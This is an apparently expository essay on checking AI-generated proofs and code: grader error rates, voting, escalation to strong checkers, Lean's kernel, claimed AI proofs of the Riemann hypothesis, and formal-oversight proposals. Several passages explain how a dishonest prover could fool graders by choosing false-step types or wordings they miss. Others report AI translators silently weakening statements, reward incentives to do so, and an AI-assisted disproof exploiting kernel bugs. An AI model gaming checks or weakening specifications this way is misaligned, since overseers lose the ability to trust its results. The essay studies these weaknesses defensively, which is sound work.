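A grader may reject a faulty proof for the wrong reason. *FaithSieve* (2026) therefore reports two scores. Binary accuracy is the share of proofs that a grader correctly calls valid or invalid, while exact accuracy also requires it to identify the first wrong step of each invalid proof. If 80% of the proofs in a set were invalid, a grader that called every proof invalid and always picked step 1 as the first wrong step would have a binary accuracy of 80%, but its exact accuracy could be close to zero.

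*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes accepting a faulty solution from blaming the wrong step. Accepting a faulty solution is the more serious error for a user who only wants to know whether to trust an answer. Blaming the wrong step can also cause problems when a prover will revise its work, since the prover may change a valid step and leave the error in place.

It isn't always clear what counts as the first wrong step. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) asks graders for the earliest step with a mathematical error or an unjustified leap, and tells them to judge plausible but poorly justified steps conservatively. Under this rule, a true statement can count as a wrong step if its proof is missing. The rule suits local checking because a grader that fills large gaps is doing the prover's work.

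*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) applied a strict standard to 21 research-level proofs that experts had judged. Its grader traced the outside results that each step relied on. The grader rejected every invalid proof but failed to verify three valid ones. Some of the invalid proofs were hard to catch because their false claims were on topics where the model's knowledge was weak and the rest of the argument was rigorous.

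The sample is too small to establish a low error rate. Three of the rejected proofs were valid, so at most 18 of the 21 were invalid. A grader that misses 15% of invalid proofs would still catch all 18 about one time in twenty.

### One wrong rejection in 1,000

Accuracy on single steps can be misleading, because a correct record passes only if the grader accepts every step. If a grader wrongly rejects each valid step with probability p, independently of the others, it accepts a flawless record of n steps with probability (1 − p)^n:

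| Wrong rejections | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 99.9% | 99% |

To accept 99% of valid 1,000-step records, a grader must wrongly reject at most one valid step in 100,000. Allowing a few failed checks, as a PCP verifier can, would be unsafe here because a forged record may contain only one false step.

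Wrong acceptances are harder to summarise with an average. Suppose steps come in 100 equally common kinds, and a grader catches every false step in 95 of them and none in the other five. It catches 95% of randomly placed errors. But a dishonest prover that knows the grader's weaknesses can choose a false step from one of those five kinds and always succeed, as long as the grader accepts the valid steps. The prover also chooses how to word its steps, so if a grader rejects a false step in one wording and accepts it in another, the prover can use the wording that the grader accepts.

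### Repeated votes

If a grader's errors are random, repeating each judgment and taking the majority removes most of them. With three independent votes, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 falls to about 3 in a million, and the chance of accepting a flawless 1,000-step record rises from 37% to 99.7%.

Voting does not correct errors that the grader makes every time. Suppose half of the wrong rejections are random and the other half fall on steps that the grader always rejects, and that one valid step in 2,000 is of this second kind. The grader then accepts at most 61% of flawless 1,000-step records, however many votes it takes.

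The results of Barkallah and colleagues suggest that graders miss many of the same errors on repeated runs. They rejected a proof if any run found an error, which should quickly catch errors that a grader misses only at random. On the AI proofs of research problems, the baseline found 54% of the errors in one run. If its misses had been independent, three runs would have found 90%, but additional runs hardly helped. For the modular method, additional runs raised the share only from 66% to 71%.

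Rejecting a proof after a single objection also increases false alarms. If a proof has 20 modules and the grader wrongly objects to 1% of valid ones, a correct proof passes one run 82% of the time but passes all of eight independent runs only 20% of the time. The call that filters out minor objections can reduce these false alarms, but it risks discarding a valid objection.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) measured how often each of two open models, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, gives the same verdict every time it grades the same proof. With a combination of specialised prompts, the rate of unanimous verdicts fell only slowly as the number of samples rose to seven, though a unanimous verdict can still be wrong.

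### Escalation to a stronger checker

A system can save resource-intensive checks for cases in which a grader that uses fewer resources gives an uncertain result. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, assume at first that the grader is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. Under this assumption, the best policy has two thresholds. The system rejects answers that score below the lower one, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the stronger checker.

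The thresholds depend on the losses assigned to checks and errors. Suppose a strong check has a loss of 1, a wrong acceptance 20 and a wrong rejection 5. Accepting an answer with score w has an expected loss of 20(1 − w), which is below 1 if w is above 0.95. Rejecting it has an expected loss of 5w, which is below 1 if w is below 0.2. The system should therefore escalate to a strong check for scores between 0.2 and 0.95. A grader that gives every answer a score near the middle saves no strong checks, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

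Real graders are often poorly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also developed a method that adjusts the thresholds using the results of the strong checks. It must send a few confident cases to the strong checker at random, because otherwise nothing would reveal the wrong answers it accepts.

They tested the method on small Sudoku puzzles that a language model filled in one digit at a time:

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
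|---|---|---|
| Cheap grader only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Escalation, 10% error target | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Escalation, 1% error target | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong checker only | 44.2% | 5.32 |

Escalation with a 1% target recovered about nine tenths of the benefit of checking every digit, with 46% fewer strong checks. The reduction was smaller on the hardest MATH problems tested, where the weak checker's scores were less decisive. Escalation solved 60% of these problems with two strong checks per problem, while using the strong checker on every solution solved 63.5% with 2.8 checks per problem.

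The method controls the share of wrong answers that the system accepts without a strong check. Kiyani and colleagues prove this for any sequence of answers, including one that depends on earlier verdicts, but the guarantee is loose at first. At 95% confidence, with 10,000 wrong answers and random checks on 10% of confident cases, the theorem still allows the error rate to exceed its target by about ten percentage points. In the experiments, error rates settled close to their 15% target.

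The guarantee is also an average over all answers, so the wrong acceptances can all involve one kind of step. If a dishonest prover finds a false step that scores above the upper threshold, and the system sends 10% of such cases to the strong checker, the system accepts the step nine times in ten.

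## Proof checkers in use on AI output

Proof assistants, unlike trained graders, accept only proofs written in a formal language with fixed rules. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing is about 500,000 lines long and took people about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI system Claude generated a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

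### How the kernel checks a proof

People and AI systems can use any tools to look for a Lean proof. Lean turns what they write into an expression called a term, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks the term against the claimed statement. If the kernel is correct, errors in the other tools cannot cause it to accept a false statement.

Every term has a type, which specifies what kind of thing it is. In Lean, a statement is a type, and its proofs are the terms of that type. A proof of A → B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so modus ponens is function application. The proof of p → p, which took five lines with schemes K and S, becomes `fun h : p => h`, a function that returns the proof it receives. Since h has type p and the function returns h, the kernel infers that the function has type p → p. It then checks this type against the statement.

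Longer proofs cite earlier theorems by name. The kernel looks up the statement of a cited theorem but does not recheck its proof. The kernel can therefore check theorems separately, like proof lines that name their premises. Most projects build on Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

### Computations that the proof leaves out

When a proof applies a function to an argument, Lean's kernel has to check that the argument has the type the function expects. The two types can be written differently, as long as computing them gives the same result. For instance, `rfl` proves that anything equals itself, and the kernel accepts it as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 after computing that 2 + 2 is 4.

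The same method proves the result of any finite computation. A short term can prove that the 1,000 permutations multiply to p by referring to a program that multiplies them, and the kernel then carries out the 999 multiplications. The proof does not contain the running products, so it helps a constant-depth circuit no more than a bare answer would. A TC0 circuit family that could check every Lean proof could compute permutation products, which is impossible if TC0 differs from NC1. An AC0 family that could check every Lean proof could compute parity, which has been proven impossible.

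The computation needed to check a proof can be far longer than the proof. The number 10¹² has only 13 digits, so a short proof can make Lean's kernel run a loop 10¹² times. More generally, a proof of polynomial length can establish that a program accepts within 2ⁿ steps. Some problems that take exponential time provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no polynomial-time program can reproduce the kernel's result on every proof. Lean therefore falls outside Cook and Reckhow's definition of a proof system. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that no algorithm can decide Lean's equality in every case. A kernel therefore sometimes fails to accept a term that is correct in theory, which makes it incomplete but not unsound.

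The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, gives some idea of how often long computations occur. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran an alternative kernel called lean4lean on the proof's 175,187 files. All but five passed with the default settings. The other five reached the step limit while running a program inside the kernel, and they passed once Sutherland raised the limit. Many of the other files may also leave shorter computations to the kernel.

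### What a local record would contain

A locally checkable version would have to write these computations down, giving the type of every part of a term and, for every equality, the steps that turn one side into the other. Each step would include the rule it uses, such as replacing a name with its definition, and point to the expressions before and after.

Applying a function takes more care because its variable may occur in many places in a large expression. The record could copy the expression piece by piece, or keep a linked list of pending replacements, like the linked assumptions in a step-by-step proof. Each check would follow a few pointers and compare a few symbols.

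If the kernel takes T steps, the record of Jahanjou and colleagues has length T times a power of log T. This is modest compared with the kernel's work, but the proof's length does not usefully limit the record's length, as the loop of 10¹² steps shows.

A record of every machine instruction used to check the Riemann proof would fill roughly 400 terabytes, about 6,500 times as much as the 61.6-gigabyte file containing the exported proof. The fastest kernel that Sutherland tried, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. At two billion instructions per second on each thread, that is at most about 25 trillion instructions, and the estimate allows 16 bytes for each. Batcher's sorting network, which would check the memory accesses, has about 1,000 layers for a list of this length, so writing out every layer would bring the total to around 400 petabytes. A record of logical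 steps instead of machine instructions should be much shorter.

Some proof assistants come closer to local checking. In Metamath, each step only substitutes expressions for the variables of an earlier statement, so the checker never has to run a program. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes systems based on simple type theory that perform numerical calculations using the basic rules of inference. A log of those inferences would contain much of what Lean leaves out.

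A proof checker could also set a fixed limit on the kernel's steps per theorem. Provers would then have to split a long computation into smaller theorems that state the intermediate results, as the running products do. This would prevent a short proof from requiring a very long computation to check, though it would not give constant depth in the strict sense.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

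On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he published only the Lean code, about 17 million lines, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any such code. Does the Lean statement mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem? Does Lean compile the code without errors? Is the result at the end of the code really that statement? Does the proof depend on a kernel bug? The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day and certified the proof as correct.

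Mathlib already contained the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it, which finished well before anyone had a proof. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the statement excludes that point.

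Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. To answer the third question, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this file with the theorem in Alpöge's code. Without this comparison, a prover could change a definition and prove a different theorem under the same name. The checks on a tableau's top row have the same purpose.

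For the fourth question, several kernels written in different programming languages checked the export. According to Sutherland, nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. Con-leche checked about 1.47 million declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, using about 8 milliseconds of processor time for each. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof, but a newer version of con-leche supported it.

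Sutherland also confirmed that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. This check matters because the kernel accepts any statement that a file declares as an axiom.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he describes using Claude Code, as Sutherland did, so the AI system that helped find the proof also helped run some of the checks. But the scripts and logs are public, and the kernels do not depend on Claude's judgment.

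On November 25, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, which makes it over 200 times shorter than the earlier proof. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein compiled all 794 files of the short edition and ran six kernels on it, all of which accepted it. The whole run took five hours. That time is hard to compare with the times for the longer proof, because Lean's own kernels use only one thread and take much longer than the others. Line count is also a poor guide to the kernel's work, because Lean can expand one line into a large term.

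On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo in ordinary prose. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Nobody had to read the 17 million lines that way to accept them. Understanding the argument still takes a great deal of work, though. Rubinstein's 265-page guide leaves 13 of the main steps as hypotheses, which are proved only in Lean.

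### Whether the statement says what its author meant

A kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement is the intended one. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives the example of a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any exponent n of at least 3. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Since the statement is false, nobody can prove it, and the mistake would soon come to light.

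Statements that are too weak are more dangerous, because they have valid proofs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from FaithformBench, a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The text to translate was the deliberately wrong step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51"; the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The translator made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so anything follows from that assumption, and the false step became a provable theorem. All the specially trained translators in the test made silent changes of this kind, and those best at translating correct statements made the most.

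Another system that Tolmach and Klaus cite produced statements of graduate-level mathematics, of which 89.5% compiled but only 60.5% were faithful. At least three in ten of the statements that compiled were therefore unfaithful. Rewarding an AI system for any proof the kernel accepts gives it an incentive to weaken the statement.

OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and Buzzard found about 38 cases in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that it did.

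The usual reply is that people can check the statement themselves because it is much shorter than its proof. This worked well for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement uses definitions that experts had already examined, but it works less well when the definitions a statement needs are missing from Mathlib. For example, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of new code.

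The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to Xena, the definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines, most of them AI-generated. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases on the list, and he considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a wrong definition left a group off the list, the theorem would normally be false and so impossible to prove. But if the theorem says only that every finite simple group is on the list, a proof does not rule out a definition that wrongly adds a group.

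### A false disproof that two kernels accepted

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, but the proof exploited a bug.

De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that Lean's kernel failed to check some of the arguments in a certain kind of nested definition. A prover that put a badly formed argument there could derive a contradiction, and from it any statement. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

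A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. The proof was constructed so that the old nanoda accepted the part that Lean's kernel ignored. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

Paulson, who develops the proof assistant Isabelle, draws two lessons. One is that Lean's kernel contains too much. In set theory or simple type theory, developers can build complicated definitions outside the kernel from a few basic rules, so mistakes in the construction cannot lead to contradictions. This takes more work, but the Collatz bug was in the kind of feature that Paulson would keep out of the kernel.

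The other lesson concerns the stored proof, which Paulson considers unnecessary. As of late July 2026, Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had found an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In the design Paulson prefers, only the kernel's rules can create an object of type "theorem", so users can trust any such object without a record of its proof.

De Moura replies that an independent kernel still helps, since the false disproof needed two different bugs in two programs. OpenAI's Daniel Selsam then searched Lean's kernel with an AI system that specialises in security and found more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. These cases weaken Paulson's second objection, although they came from a deliberate search for bugs, not from proofs presented as genuine. Stored proofs also help when the prover is untrusted, because without one a second party has to run the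 prover's own code to repeat the check. The people who checked the Riemann proof could instead run their kernels on an exported file that contained no executable code.

In October 2026 Lean's developers added verified kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory is inconsistent. Lean's official kernel checked this proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle undermine it. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

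A correct kernel can still fail if the software that runs it is faulty. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) reports a bug in Lean's function for cutting pieces out of text, which made a very short bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear correct. The bug was outside the kernel and affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version in which Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof. Running several kernels written in other languages guards against such errors. Con-ron is a Rust translation of con-leche with a proof that it follows the same method, so a bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to affect both.

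Size is becoming a problem for these extra checks. Buzzard could not compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura reports proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. The current way of running external kernels cannot handle that much, so Lean's developers are working on making the files more compact and rechecking only what has changed.

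### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Software raises a further difficulty, because a proof about a program has to describe the program correctly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are about compiled code, the instructions a processor executes, so they don't depend on a translation of the source code into mathematics.

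The statements came from existing fuzz tests, programs that feed a library random inputs and check for crashes. A test can try only some inputs. Under the corresponding theorem, the test program will not crash with a memory error on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The theorem covers the library only as the test program uses it and does not cover whether the library's output is correct.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs, written in the proof assistant Rocq instead of Lean, total about 180 million lines. The proof for a program with 18,000 instructions takes about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The code is for RISC-V processors, and the proofs do not cover multithreading, libraries loaded at run time, or hardware faults.

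While working on the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In a few cases it also proved more than the absence of crashes. For example, it proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. To test this description, the project ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known special cases. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this kind of comparison because it can expose errors in a formal description with little effort, although it cannot prove that the description is right.

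Descriptions that AI systems write from source code are often wrong. Tolmach and Klaus report a test in which Claude had to describe how etcd, a database that runs on several machines, implements the Raft protocol. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper, and the result passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Leading models' descriptions in this test scored close to 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

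Human experts make such mistakes too. The firm Symbolic Software (2026) found that a formal specification of ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, computed a different function from the official standard. The company Cryspen had written the specification in August 2024 for its library libcrux. Proving that the program matched the specification would have exposed the discrepancy, but the developers had told the proof tool to accept that part without proof. A status file still listed that part as verified. Symbolic Software also describes a bug in an unverified layer of the library that corrupted the results of the verified code above it.

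In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen that the company has always explained what it verifies and what it assumes, and that it was revising its documentation to be more precise. An exact list of assumptions is useful because outsiders can check it. An Ethereum Foundation audit of SP1, a system that certifies that a program ran correctly, examined its Lean code to separate what the developers had proved from what they had assumed, including the consistency of the program's memory.

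### Proposals to require proofs routinely

In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems attach a machine-checkable proof to every answer they give in certain regulated areas. They call this proof-carrying output. An authority publishes a rule φ, and an input x and output y comply if φ(x, y) = 1. The idea extends proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run.

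In Avni and colleagues' system, the person or company using an answer has independent programs check its proof. Before acting on the answer, the user also records on an unalterable ledger a cryptographic commitment to the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the time and the checker's version. The proof stays private until an audit. Because of this record, nobody can replace the proof after something goes wrong, or deny having relied on it. Avni and colleagues regard the record as their main contribution to security. They have working examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations.

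The rules must be decidable by a program, such as statements about every item on a finite list or every moment of a finite recording. An example is "whenever an obstacle is closer than 10 metres, the car brakes within five readings". If the recording is part of the input, a constant-depth circuit can check this rule without a certificate, using an OR gate for each group of readings and an AND gate over all the groups. Here the proof is useful for its audit trail. Rules that involve a long calculation may still need a written record of the steps.

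Avni and colleagues say their proposal does not cover free prose, the authenticity of the inputs, or whether the published rule is the right one. Under the proposal, a public authority decides on the rule instead of the AI developer, so everyone can at least examine the same rule.

In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, Max von Hippel makes a broader proposal called scalable formal oversight. A user asks an AI system for a calculator app, for example, and then for a proof that the app has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviour. A proof assistant checks the proof. The properties to be proved can be quite general, and von Hippel thinks they can in effect express the values the AI system should follow. The agenda also includes programs that monitor an AI system's actions and enforce formal rules about what it may access.

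Von Hippel acknowledges that the method works only for what people can prove or disprove. It would not stop a model from explaining how to make a chemical weapon, and it costs more than having no safety system. It also doesn't address the wider effects of profitable but risky uses of AI. Von Hippel still sees reason to pursue it because von Hippel knows of no better solution to the problems it does solve.

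"No unintended behaviour" is harder to specify than the absence of crashes, because someone first has to define the intended behaviour. The operating system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code and a proof that it does exactly what its specification says. According to Tolmach and Klaus, experts spent years working on the specification. AI systems can now write much of such a proof, but people still have to decide what it should prove.
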